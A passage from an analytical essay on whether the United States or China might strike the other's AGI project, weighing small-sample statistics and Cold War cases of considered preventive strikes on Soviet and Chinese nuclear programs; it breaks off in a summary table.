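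Past restraint also does not show how close leaders came to striking. A leader who put the benefit of striking a great power's missile plants at 7 and the cost at 11 would have held back, and so would one who put the benefit at 7 and the cost at 100. The first would need only moderately higher stakes to change course, while the second would need stakes about fourteen times as high.

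## The case that the record is small and made up of cheap targets

People who distrust the historical record object that it contains few cases, that governments mostly chose targets they could strike without losing much, and that leaders deciding about AGI might see more at stake than anyone in the record did.

### What three refusals can tell us

Opportunities to strike are harder to count than strikes. A year in which nobody thought of attacking the Soviet Union is little evidence of what makes leaders hold back, so the relevant cases are those in which a government seriously considered an attack. A reasonable list has three cases, none of which ended in a strike: the United States considered attacking the Soviet nuclear program in 1945–49 and the Chinese program in 1960–64, and the Soviet Union considered attacking the Chinese program in 1969.

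Suppose that each opportunity carried the same unknown chance of a strike, π, and that the outcome of one did not affect the others. The probability of three refusals in a row is then (1 − π)³. If π were 10 percent, three refusals would be the likely result, with a probability of 73 percent. If π were 50 percent, they would happen one time in eight. By convention, statisticians reject a value of π that would have produced such a result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that survives, called the 95 percent upper bound, is

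1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Three refusals are therefore compatible with a strike rate as high as 63 percent.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an upper limit on the rate of a side effect when no patient in a small trial suffers it. The limit is 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of patients and α is the accepted chance of error. They warn researchers not to conclude that a treatment is harmless because it hurt nobody in a small trial. By the same formula, ruling out a strike rate above 10 percent with 95 percent confidence would require 29 opportunities without a strike.

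Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess for the probability of a strike, rather than an upper bound. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the rule in its usual form: if something has gone the same way all n times so far, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After three refusals, the probability of a fourth is 4/5, which leaves 20 percent for a strike. The rule assumes that before the first case, every strike rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary strike and one imaginary refusal to the three real refusals, which makes one strike in five cases.

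That starting assumption gives a 50 percent chance of a strike at the first opportunity, which is hard to defend when the target is a great power. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events for this reason. In 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, the rule would have given even odds of nuclear war within the year. The essay proposes taking the starting figure from similar cases or common sense, and replacing 1/(n + 2) with 1/(n + M + 2), where a larger M means a lower starting figure.

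With M = 18, the chance of a strike starts at 5 percent, and three refusals lower it only to 4.3 percent. Under Laplace's assumption, the same refusals lower it from 50 percent to 20 percent. Most of the difference between 4.3 and 20 percent comes from what each person believed before looking at the record.

The record is even shorter for the claim most relevant to AI, which is about great powers that already have nuclear weapons. Only the 1969 case applies, and with a single refusal the upper bound is 95 percent and Laplace's estimate is 33 percent. Fuhrmann notes that some prominent Americans also called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, after it had the bomb. Adding that to the longer list as a fourth opportunity lowers the list's upper bound to 53 percent and its estimate to 17 percent.

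### Why counting years does not help

It is tempting to reply that great powers have gone about eighty years without such an attack. Counting years does produce much smaller numbers, and counting months produces smaller ones still:

| What counts as one trial | Trials without a strike | 95% upper bound per trial | Laplace's estimate per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three episodes | 3 | 63% | 20% |
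| A calendar year within the episodes | 11 | 24% | 8% |
| A month within those years | 132 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Any year from 1946 to 2026 | 81 | 3.6% | 1.2% |

The percentages shrink because each applies to a shorter time. The upper bounds for episodes, and for the years and months within them, are equivalent and cover the same eleven years. If you convert the yearly or monthly bound back to an episode of average length, a little under four years, you get 63 percent again.

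Laplace's rule can give different estimates for the same period depending on how long each trial is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of an imaginary region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. If the decade is one trial, the rule gives a 67 percent chance that the next decade will be quiet too. If the decade is ten yearly trials, the same evidence gives a 52 percent chance. The results differ because, before any evidence, the rule gives a quiet decade even odds when trials are decades but only one chance in eleven when they are years.

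Their solution is a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time. After T years without an event, the probability of getting through another t years without one is 1/(1 + t/T). Applied to the eleven years in which leaders considered striking a great power, the formula gives a 25 percent chance of a strike in another episode of average length. That is slightly higher than Laplace's figure for episodes, so counting years instead of episodes does not make a strike look less likely. Sevilla and Erdil caution that their formula is a poor guide when there are good prior reasons to expect an event to take a long time, as many people think there are here.

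More fundamentally, the years are not separate tests. In 1963 President Kennedy's government had much the same members, the same adversary and the same fear of nuclear war as in 1962, so another year of restraint was largely a continuation of the last. The formula that Carter and Woolson use assumes that the patients are independent, so a doctor who examined the same three patients every month for years could still count only three.

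The full eighty-year record shows that governments seldom seriously consider attacking a great power. That is a reason for optimism if AI leaves their motives roughly unchanged, but people who fear a strike expect AI to change those motives.

### A comparison with weaker states

A rate for great powers is more informative when compared with a rate for other states. Outside ongoing wars, states have carried out about six attacks or campaigns on the nuclear programs of weaker, nonnuclear countries: Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, the American-led strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, and the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

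Fuhrmann describes several attacks that states considered but did not carry out. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help it attack an installation there known as the Y Plant, but Washington did not respond positively. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984. South Korea considered raiding North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon as early as 1991, and the United States considered attacking the North Korean program in 1994.

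That makes roughly six attacks and five abandoned plans, so about half of the opportunities led to an attack. If leaders had treated the Soviet and Chinese programs the same way, there would still have been about a one-in-eight chance of three refusals in a row. The tally is therefore too small to establish that leaders treat great powers differently. Hardly anyone doubts that they do, but that confidence comes far more from understanding what a war with a great power would mean than from the count.

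### How governments chose their targets

Even a long list of strikes could mislead, because governments choose which targets to strike. Israel suffered little from its raids on Osiraq and al Kibar partly because it picked easy targets. It would be rash to conclude from such raids that a government would not attack a harder target if it had much more to gain.

Political scientist Robert Schub's *Unfair fights* (2017) offers the best statistical evidence that preventive attacks are concentrated among unequal opponents. In Fearon's model, the size of the power shift that provokes an attack does not depend on which side is stronger at the outset. Schub changes this by assuming, realistically, that fighting a strong opponent brings heavier losses than fighting a weak one and that an even fight is harder to predict. One measure of that uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning.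 It is 0.25 when the sides are equal and below 0.05 when one of them has a 95 percent chance. Leaders who dislike risk will therefore accept a larger loss of power to avoid an even fight.

Schub then tests the idea on states whose rivals were pursuing nuclear weapons and finds that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state. Conflict is less likely when the rising state is about to draw level with its rival, although many scholars have considered that the classic condition for war.

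An earlier poster on the same research, *Unfair Fights*, estimates the size of the effect. It covers 113 episodes in which a state had a rival with a nuclear program and 16 in which power shifted between major powers. The baseline probability of preventive conflict was 16 percent. That probability was, on average, 21 percentage points higher for a very uneven pair, such as the United States and Iraq after 1987, than for a fairly even one, such as Egypt and Iraq after 1976. Schub considers this good news for relations between the United States and China.

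If Schub is right, a rough balance of power discourages preventive attacks even before anyone considers nuclear weapons, which supports the case for restraint. But seven-eighths of the episodes behind the poster's estimate are about nuclear programs, and only one-eighth are about shifts between major powers. In Schub's model, an even balance only raises the size of the shift needed to start a war, and people who worry about a strike on an AI project think AGI could cause a very large shift. Schub's result therefore makes an attack over a modest lead in AI look less likely, but leaves open what would happen if leaders expected to lose everything.

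Selection can also make leaders look more willing to strike than they are. A plan enters the record if officials discussed it long enough to leave documents behind. If a president rejected the idea of bombing Soviet missile factories in one conversation, historians may never hear of it. The three recorded refusals would then be the ones that came closest to a strike, among a much larger number of refusals, and the real strike rate would be lower than in the sample. Some governments may never discuss a strike at all. Fuhrmann's example is Zambia, which might have felt threatened by a South African bomb in the 1970s but had almost no means of destroying the facilities by itself.

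### The finding that retaliation does not deter

A study that includes abandoned plans gives a less distorted view than a list of raids. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that such cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target state had a highly autocratic government, or when the two states' foreign policy interests conflicted. In a 2009 draft, they had reported that states were more likely to attack if they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

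By contrast, the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attacks, and worries about international condemnation did not seem to either. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept substantial harm to themselves when they believe a particular country's bomb would be a serious threat. This is the most direct statistical support for the view that high stakes can outweigh great harm. The 2026 war with Iran happened long after their data end, but it fits this view well.

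Their coefficient for violent conflict, which measures how strongly past fighting is associated with a strike or a serious plan, is 2.845. Its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is 1.006. In a logistic model, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, this would mean that past fighting multiplies the odds by about 17, with a 95 percent range from about 2.4 to 124. The link is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is hard to estimate precisely, which is typical of research on rare events.

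In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same result to three decimal places. This rules out a calculation error, but it does not show whether Fuhrmann and Kreps judged each historical case correctly or whether another reasonable model would give a similar answer.

The main difficulty in applying the study to AI is that it covers only nonnuclear targets. Attackers were not deterred by the retaliation these states could carry out themselves, with aircraft, missiles or troops. But a government that accepts the loss of some aircraft, or even a regional war, might not accept the destruction of its largest cities. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the threat of such destruction protects the great powers, as people who expect restraint believe.

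The finding is also less secure for conventional retaliation than it sounds. In the later chapter, Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that fear of condemnation helped dissuade India from bombing Kahuta. He adds in a footnote that many such factors were insignificant in the statistical analysis. With so few events, a deterrent that stopped some governments can easily fail to show up in the statistics. Serious plans are also ambiguous evidence, since India's plan against Kahuta shows both a willingness to attack and a deterrent that stopped the attack.

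The results on threat are more useful. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, the two governments' interests conflict in many places, and China is an autocracy. By Fuhrmann and Kreps's standards, all three are reasons for Washington to feel threatened by a Chinese program. Beijing has somewhat less reason to feel threatened by an American one, because the United States is a democracy, though Chinese leaders probably do not find this reassuring. These results help explain how badly each government would want to stop the other, but the study cannot show what either would risk to do so.

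### The missing combination

Past cases can be sorted by how much leaders thought was at stake and how much an attack might cost. In this table, high stakes mean that leaders thought their country's survival depended on stopping the program, and high cost means that an attack could plausibly lead to nuclear war. People who distrust the record would fill it in roughly like this:

| | Low cost | High cost |
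|---|---|---|
| **Low or moderate stakes** | Mixed: the United States struck Iraqi plants in 1993 and 1998 but declined to bomb al Kibar | No strike: the Soviet Union left China's program alone in 1969 |
| **High stakes** | Strike: Israel bombed Osiraq in 1981 | No clear case |

Osiraq belongs in the high-stakes row because Israel's leaders believed an Iraqi bomb would threaten their country's survival. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said after the raid that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs, and "this country and this people would have been lost." Begin could remove that danger by sending a few aircraft against a country that had no nuclear weapons.

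One theory is that leaders never attack when they expect heavy losses. Another is that they attack despite heavy expected losses if the stakes are high enough, as they would under the simple rule of weighing expected benefits against expected losses. Both theories predict no strike on China in 1969 if the stakes were moderate, and neither rules out a strike on Osiraq. Their predictions differ only when the stakes and the expected losses are both high. If the record contains no such cases, it cannot favor one theory over the other.

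More cases of the familiar kinds would not help. We would learn a great deal about attacks on weak states from another hundred raids like the one on Osiraq, but nothing about where the limit lies for strong ones. Similarly, an engineer can't determine whether a bridge will carry a freight train by watching cars cross it for eighty years.

Two cases, the North Korean crisis of 1994 and the 2026 war with Iran, come closer to the missing combination. In 1994, an American attack could have started a major conventional war in Korea. William Perry, then the secretary of defense, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop" the North's nuclear program. A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis before that willingness was tested. Neither North Korea nor Iran could have started a nuclear war, so neither case supplies the missing combination.

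*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons both for and against expecting the United States or China to attack the other's AI program. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. But the paper also suggests that either country might risk nuclear war to keep its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Its precedent is the Cuban missile crisis, which was not an attempt to stop a rival from developing a weapon. Researchers probably have to look beyond strikes on nuclear programs to learn how great powers behave when the stakes are high and attacking is dangerous.

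It is disputed whether the decision to leave the Soviet nuclear program alone in 1945–49 belongs in the empty cell. If it does, the record has only one observation where it matters most, which is too few to locate the limit very precisely.

### When a few cases are enough

People who expect restraint have a good reply to much of this, which is that someone who understands an event's causes can forecast it without a long series of cases. Laplace made the same point about his own rule. He applied it to some 5,000 years of sunrises and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at about 1.8 million to one, but he added that the odds were far higher for anyone who knew what governs the days and seasons. Similarly, a person who knows why leaders avoid nuclear war has better evidence than three refusals.

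Laplace's calculation can give a much lower chance of a strike if it allows for the possibility that fear of nuclear retaliation is an absolute barrier. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the barrier is absolute, so that the strike rate is zero, and otherwise considers every strike rate equally likely. Three refusals to strike are certain if the barrier is absolute and have a probability of one in four if it is not. The odds in favor of an absolute barrier therefore rise to four to one, and the chance of a strike at the next opportunity is 4 percent instead of 20. For someone who starts out 90 percent sure of the barrier, the chance is about half a percent.

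These low figures depend on the initial confidence, so the evidence for the mechanism has to justify that confidence. For the mechanism to work, an attacker must believe that enough of the target's nuclear weapons would survive and that the target might use them in response to this particular attack. That belief must be the reason the attacker holds back, and it must be strong enough to deter an attacker who thinks that waiting would be disastrous.

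The best supported part is that the weapons would survive. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a country with AGI could not count on destroying a well-prepared rival's arsenal in a single strike, or on stopping every missile fired in return. Both tasks are very complex, and nobody can test a plan for them under real conditions. The defender can also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. If Fearon is right, even a country far behind in AI will still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Mueller warns that leaders may still misjudge what AGI can do.

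It is less certain that an attacker would expect a nuclear response. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Tempting Fate* discusses a book by the political scientist Paul Avey on why states without nuclear weapons challenge states that have them. Avey's cases include the Soviet Union's confrontation with the United States over Berlin in 1948–49, China's war against American forces in Korea, and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on the countries that own them, but those challengers did not bomb the American mainland, and Egypt attacked Israeli forces in territory Israel had occupied since 1967. A missile strike on a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be much more provocative.

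Historical documents could show whether fear of retaliation held leaders back. The most useful would be private records in which leaders who wanted to strike, and thought a strike would work, gave nuclear retaliation as their reason for not striking. Memoirs and public speeches are weaker evidence, because a politician may find it easier to cite the risk of nuclear war than to admit doubting the intelligence. Evidence that a government became less willing to attack as its rival's arsenal grew, while relations between the two stayed equally hostile, would also suggest that fear of retaliation mattered.

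The most useful case for thinking about AGI would be one in which a leader was convinced that the country's survival depended on a strike but still refused because of the likely retaliation. We would learn more from one well-documented case of that kind than from any number of raids on weak states.

Leaders may also have held back because they doubted that bombing would work, because allies objected, or because they decided they could live with the rival's bomb. Any of these explanations would count against the mechanism. A refusal for one of these reasons would not predict what a leader would do if that reason no longer applied. In two of the three opportunities to strike a great power, the target had no nuclear weapons of its own, so fear of its arsenal cannot have stopped the United States.

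## Why strikes on the Soviet Union and China were considered and rejected

Officials who argued against attacking the Soviet Union or China did so mainly because they feared the war that might follow, doubted that an attack would work, thought they could live with the threat, or had moral or political objections. Fear of a terrible war would also discourage an attack on an AI project in a nuclear-armed country. The argument that the United States could live with China's bomb would not apply to AI if leaders found that threat unbearable.

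### The American debate about the Soviet Union, 1945–54

On August 6, 1945, the day the United States bombed Hiroshima, Major General Orvil Anderson gave an interview about how to prevent another world war. Anderson, who soon became the first commandant of the Air War College, wanted a group of "strategic thinkers" to advise the president and Congress whenever a foreign country threatened the peace. Under his plan, the United States would order that country to stop and, if it refused, attack it with B-29 bombers. Prebeck (1993), in *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?*, quotes the interview and finds that preventive war had a vocal minority of supporters into the early 1950s, including civilian heads of the Defense Department, officers and ordinary citizens. The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea became widespread in American planning for air war. But leaders often advocated it cryptically,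 because many Americans believed their country should never strike first.

American intelligence knew too little about where the Soviets were building their bomb for a quick raid like Israel's on Osiraq. A preventive attack would have meant atomic war on Soviet cities and industry, and even that might have failed. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had time. In July the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the next month.

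The test made the danger look much closer. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, led the team that drafted NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950. According to the chapter *NSC-68* in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous fall. The Soviet Union could not yet do serious damage to the United States in a surprise attack, but Nitze's team expected that it would be able to by 1954. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while the Soviets could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling weapons into harbors on merchant ships.

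The Soviet Union was a hostile rival that was gaining strength quickly, could not credibly promise restraint, and was still much weaker in the weapons that mattered most. In Fearon's model, these conditions make preventive war attractive. Nitze's team considered attacking but rejected the idea in NSC-68, for practical and moral reasons. They thought that atomic bombing alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

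*Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg 1999) argues that NSC-68 is often misread as a defensive document. On its reading, the aim was to make the United States strong enough militarily to force the Soviets to retreat without fighting, through a "policy of calculated and gradual coercion." Nitze later described this strategy as one of "taking increased risks of general war." The government never carried it out. Rearmament took about two years to change the military balance, and by then the Truman administration was about to leave office. In January 1953 Nitze compared the country to a "hedge-hog" that nobody would want to attack but that gave its enemies little to fear.

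In public, Truman's government rejected preventive war. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called in August 1950 for a war to bring about peace, the administration disowned the speech. Truman told a radio audience a week later that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Anderson lost his post that September after telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if he got the order.

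In September 1953, a month after the Soviets tested their first thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower wrote privately to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles about preventive war. If the burden of an endless arms race became too great, he reasoned, Americans might have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment. But in August 1954 he told reporters that preventive war had become impossible because it would leave cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead. Trachtenberg finds that the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy by the end of that year.

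Historians disagree about how seriously Americans considered preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* notes that Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were among those who expressed its logic, but concludes that the idea never got a serious hearing in the United States. *The Immorality of Preventive War*, a historian's essay for History News Network, recalls that Americans dismissed Cold War advocates of preventive war as "a crowd of loonies." Trachtenberg concluded from the documents that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realized, according to Robert Jervis's summary in a discussion of Trachtenberg's book of essays (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*). Richard Betts adds that Trachtenberg had not expected to find this. But Betts thinks Trachtenberg is a little too sympathetic to preventive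 thinking, and other reviewers doubt that enough documents are open to support many of the book's arguments with great confidence.

Trachtenberg is more convincing on the narrower question of whether serious people considered preventive war, since Nitze and Eisenhower both did. This helps the case for restraint, because a refusal means more when the people who refused had been tempted.

The influence of moral objections is harder to judge. *Historical Trends on Preemption* ranks a strong American aversion to starting wars as probably the most important explanation for restraint. It also credits the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler. But officials usually raised moral objections alongside practical ones, and they could easily reject an attack on principle when they also expected it to fail.

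### American planning against China, 1960–64

On June 10, 1963, Kennedy declared that the United States "will never start a war," a pledge Bacevich recalls in *Tailors to the Emperor*. In private, Kennedy's government had much less respect for this principle. Five weeks after the speech, Kennedy instructed an envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviets would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it.

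The fullest account of this episode is *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), by two analysts at the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. It shows that Kennedy worried about a Chinese bomb from the start of his presidency. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected the first Chinese test to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted the United States to prepare to act. William Foster, who headed the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could take out the few Chinese nuclear facilities.

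In 1988 Bundy described these discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent." The documents contradict him and show that he had been the main official pursuing the idea. His later account illustrates why memoirs are poor evidence of how close a government came to attacking.

The planning began in February 1963, when the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. They replied in April with a long list of options, including a blockade, sabotage or invasion by the Nationalist Chinese on Taiwan, conventional air raids on nuclear plants, and a tactical nuclear weapon used against a single target. Even General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman and one of the most aggressive American commanders of the Cold War, advised against overt force. He warned that China might sign a treaty and then break it, and that an American attack was likely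 to bring retaliation and escalation and would be hard to justify to the rest of the world.

He saw Soviet approval of American air strikes as one way to reduce the danger, writing that it could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence" by the Chinese. China had no nuclear weapons, but it was still formally a Soviet ally, so the United States had to consider how the nuclear-armed Soviet Union might respond.

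The attempts to win Soviet approval began in May 1963, when Bundy asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for a private talk about China. Dobrynin instead complained about the multilateral force, a planned NATO missile fleet that would give West Germany a part in decisions about nuclear weapons. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the plan, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it.

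In July the envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, in Moscow. A Pentagon official's paper, prepared before the trip, ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes, so the option was at least under discussion, though some historians doubt that Kennedy had a military strike in mind when he wrote of "action." Khrushchev was not interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained," because countries without the bomb shouted the loudest. He may not have believed this, but he could hardly plot with Washington against another communist state while trying to lead the communist world.

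Kennedy's officials then looked for ways to act without the Soviets. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, visited Washington and asked for American transport and technical help for a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to Baotou, a nuclear site deep inside China, without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which he thought had rested more on hope than on realistic appraisal. The two governments agreed to set up a group to study the idea.

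The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that fall that destroying the Chinese program would be technically easy and take only a "few rather small bangs." But the conventional air attack plan that the Joint Chiefs finished in December required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Kennedy had died by then, without ever seeing a systematic analysis of what a Chinese bomb would mean or what an attack would achieve.

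### Robert Johnson's case for living with the Chinese bomb

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, supplied both analyses. In October 1963 he circulated a hundred-page study of what would follow a Chinese nuclear test. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry." He thought China was very unlikely to use the bomb first unless someone seriously attacked the mainland. It wanted the bomb mainly to deter such an attack, a point the National Security Archive also notes in its account of the study. He expected the political effects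 to be more troublesome, since China's neighbors might feel pressure to accommodate it, but thought the United States could manage them by reassuring its allies and keeping strong conventional forces in the region.

In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on direct action, in which he examined four methods. An American air attack would take too many flights, Taiwan's air force was too weak to carry out an air attack, and nobody had the agents for sabotage inside China. A parachute raid by a hundred Taiwanese commandos could do great damage to one plant but not destroy it completely, and raids on several distant plants at nearly the same time would be hard to manage.

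He acknowledged that destroying the plants would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But he cautioned that the United States might not know about all the important sites, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. Critics at home and abroad would accuse Washington of risking war, or of racism for singling out China. Even a successful attack would only "buy some time," perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its plants underground behind stronger air defenses.

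The short delay matters a great deal in the simple rule for when to strike, which assumes that a successful attack avoids the whole loss L. Suppose instead that a Chinese bomb would do the same harm every year once China had it, and that leaders discount future harm by 5 percent a year. A delay of five years then avoids a fraction of the loss equal to

1 − 1/1.05⁵ ≈ 0.22

With stakes of 10 and a 70 percent chance of success, the expected benefit falls from 7 to about 1.5. Direct losses of 2 are then enough to rule out the strike, even with no risk of nuclear retaliation. The result would be different if the attacker could use those five years to gain something permanent.

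Johnson was right that the intelligence had gaps, including some in his own study. American analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, but China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou. Johnson described the Lanzhou plant as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable," but it had produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium three months earlier. By the spring of 1964, even an attack that destroyed Lanzhou might have come too late to prevent a first test. In August the CIA still thought a test unlikely before the end of the year.

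The two studies did not persuade everyone. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, thought there was less reason to attack if China would remain cautious. Bundy, still attracted to preventive action, thought a summary of Johnson's reasoning "defused the issue too much." After the test, George Rathjens, an arms control official, challenged Johnson's comparison of the two countries' strength. He argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

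### The decision of September 1964

On September 15, 1964, with a Chinese test apparently near, Bundy, Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA Director John McCone met and agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action." The United States might still attack the plants if it was already fighting China, and it would ask the Soviets once more about acting together. President Lyndon Johnson approved the recommendations the same day. Ten days later Bundy spoke to Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its bomb on October 16.

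The title of the article in The Diplomat credits Robert Johnson with preventing a nuclear war. Burr and Richelson are more careful. President Johnson received a short summary of the studies, but nobody knows whether he read the full analysis of military action. He also had other reasons to hold back. He wanted to avoid war with China while the Vietnam conflict was growing, and he was running for reelection as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater. Burr and Richelson think the election undoubtedly had some influence, but that it is impossible to say how much.

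The exceptions suggest that the consequences of an attack mattered more to the president's advisers than a belief that the Chinese bomb was harmless. They were willing to consider bombing the plants during a war with China or with Soviet approval. Destroying the plants would have been just as valuable during a war as before one, and would have delayed the program by about as much. But the consequences would have been less serious, because the United States would already have been fighting China and could no longer be accused of starting the war. Soviet approval would also have made them less serious. McNamara's later comments support the same interpretation. That November he told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and that they should target it if the United States began heavy bombing of the North.

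China had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with, so a strike risked a conventional war in Asia, perhaps a Soviet response, and the anger of other governments.

It is less clear how high the decision-makers thought the stakes were. Kennedy called a nuclear China intolerable but died before he had to choose between allowing a Chinese nuclear test and attacking to prevent it. Johnson, who did have to choose, seems to have been much less alarmed. Bundy is the closest example of someone weighing high stakes against the serious drawbacks of an attack. He took the threat seriously and leaned toward force, but still joined the recommendation to let the test go ahead.

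U.S. officials continued to consider an attack afterward. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to decide how the United States should respond to the spread of nuclear weapons. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) reports that the committee considered preventive action even against allies but recommended "every policy short of preventive action." In the spring of 1965, navy officials who expected China to have submarine-launched missiles within a few years proposed sinking the first Chinese missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

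### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

Five years after Dobrynin dismissed concerns about the Chinese bomb, the Soviet government threatened to attack China's nuclear program. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a small island in the Ussuri River, and they clashed seriously again in Central Asia in August. Later that month Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. He argued that a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao so badly that his opponents might take power.

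By this time China had tested a hydrogen bomb and probably had a few dozen nuclear weapons, which it could deliver with bombers and medium-range missiles. China could not have matched a Soviet nuclear attack, but if the Soviet Union had failed to destroy even one or two of these weapons, it might have lost a city in its Far East.

The record of what Soviet leaders said to each other is poor. The most detailed account comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected and had heard the story from a colleague. He said that Andrei Grechko, the defense minister, wanted to use very large nuclear weapons to eliminate the Chinese threat for good. General Nikolai Ogarkov objected that one or two bombs would not destroy a country like China, and that its enormous population would fight on and trap the Soviet Union in an endless war. The leaders also worried about the American reaction.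 American officials let it be known that they would view an attack with deep concern, although Burr and Richelson cite an argument by the journalist Patrick Tyler that President Nixon seriously considered giving the Soviets tacit support.

Shevchenko's account is secondhand and concerns a much larger attack than a strike on a few nuclear plants. If it is accurate, doubt about the result and fear of a long conventional war were at least two of the reasons for restraint. It does not show that China's nuclear weapons were the main reason.

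The threat may also have been a bluff. Burr and Richelson write that it "remains to be seen" whether the Soviets intended to act, while Fuhrmann says they seriously contemplated a strike. Discussing a planned surprise attack over lunch with a foreign official would risk giving it away, but letting the threat leak could help frighten China into talks. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing's airport, and border talks began in October. Davydov's question could also have been a sincere attempt to learn how Washington would respond, like Harriman's question in Moscow in 1963.

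The uncertainty about whether the Soviets were bluffing in 1969 matters more because there are so few cases. Of the three main episodes, only the 1969 crisis involved a target that had nuclear weapons throughout. If the Soviets were bluffing, they did not turn down a chance to strike, and the very small set of cases involving nuclear-armed great powers loses its clearest example.

### What the reasons imply for AGI

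The evidence on each possible reason for restraint looks roughly like this:

| Reason for restraint | Soviet Union, 1945–54 | China, 1960–64 | China, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the war that might follow | Soviet conquest of Western Europe and, later, nuclear attacks on American cities | Attacks on Taiwan and American bases; a wider war in Asia | An endless war with China; perhaps nuclear attacks on Soviet cities |
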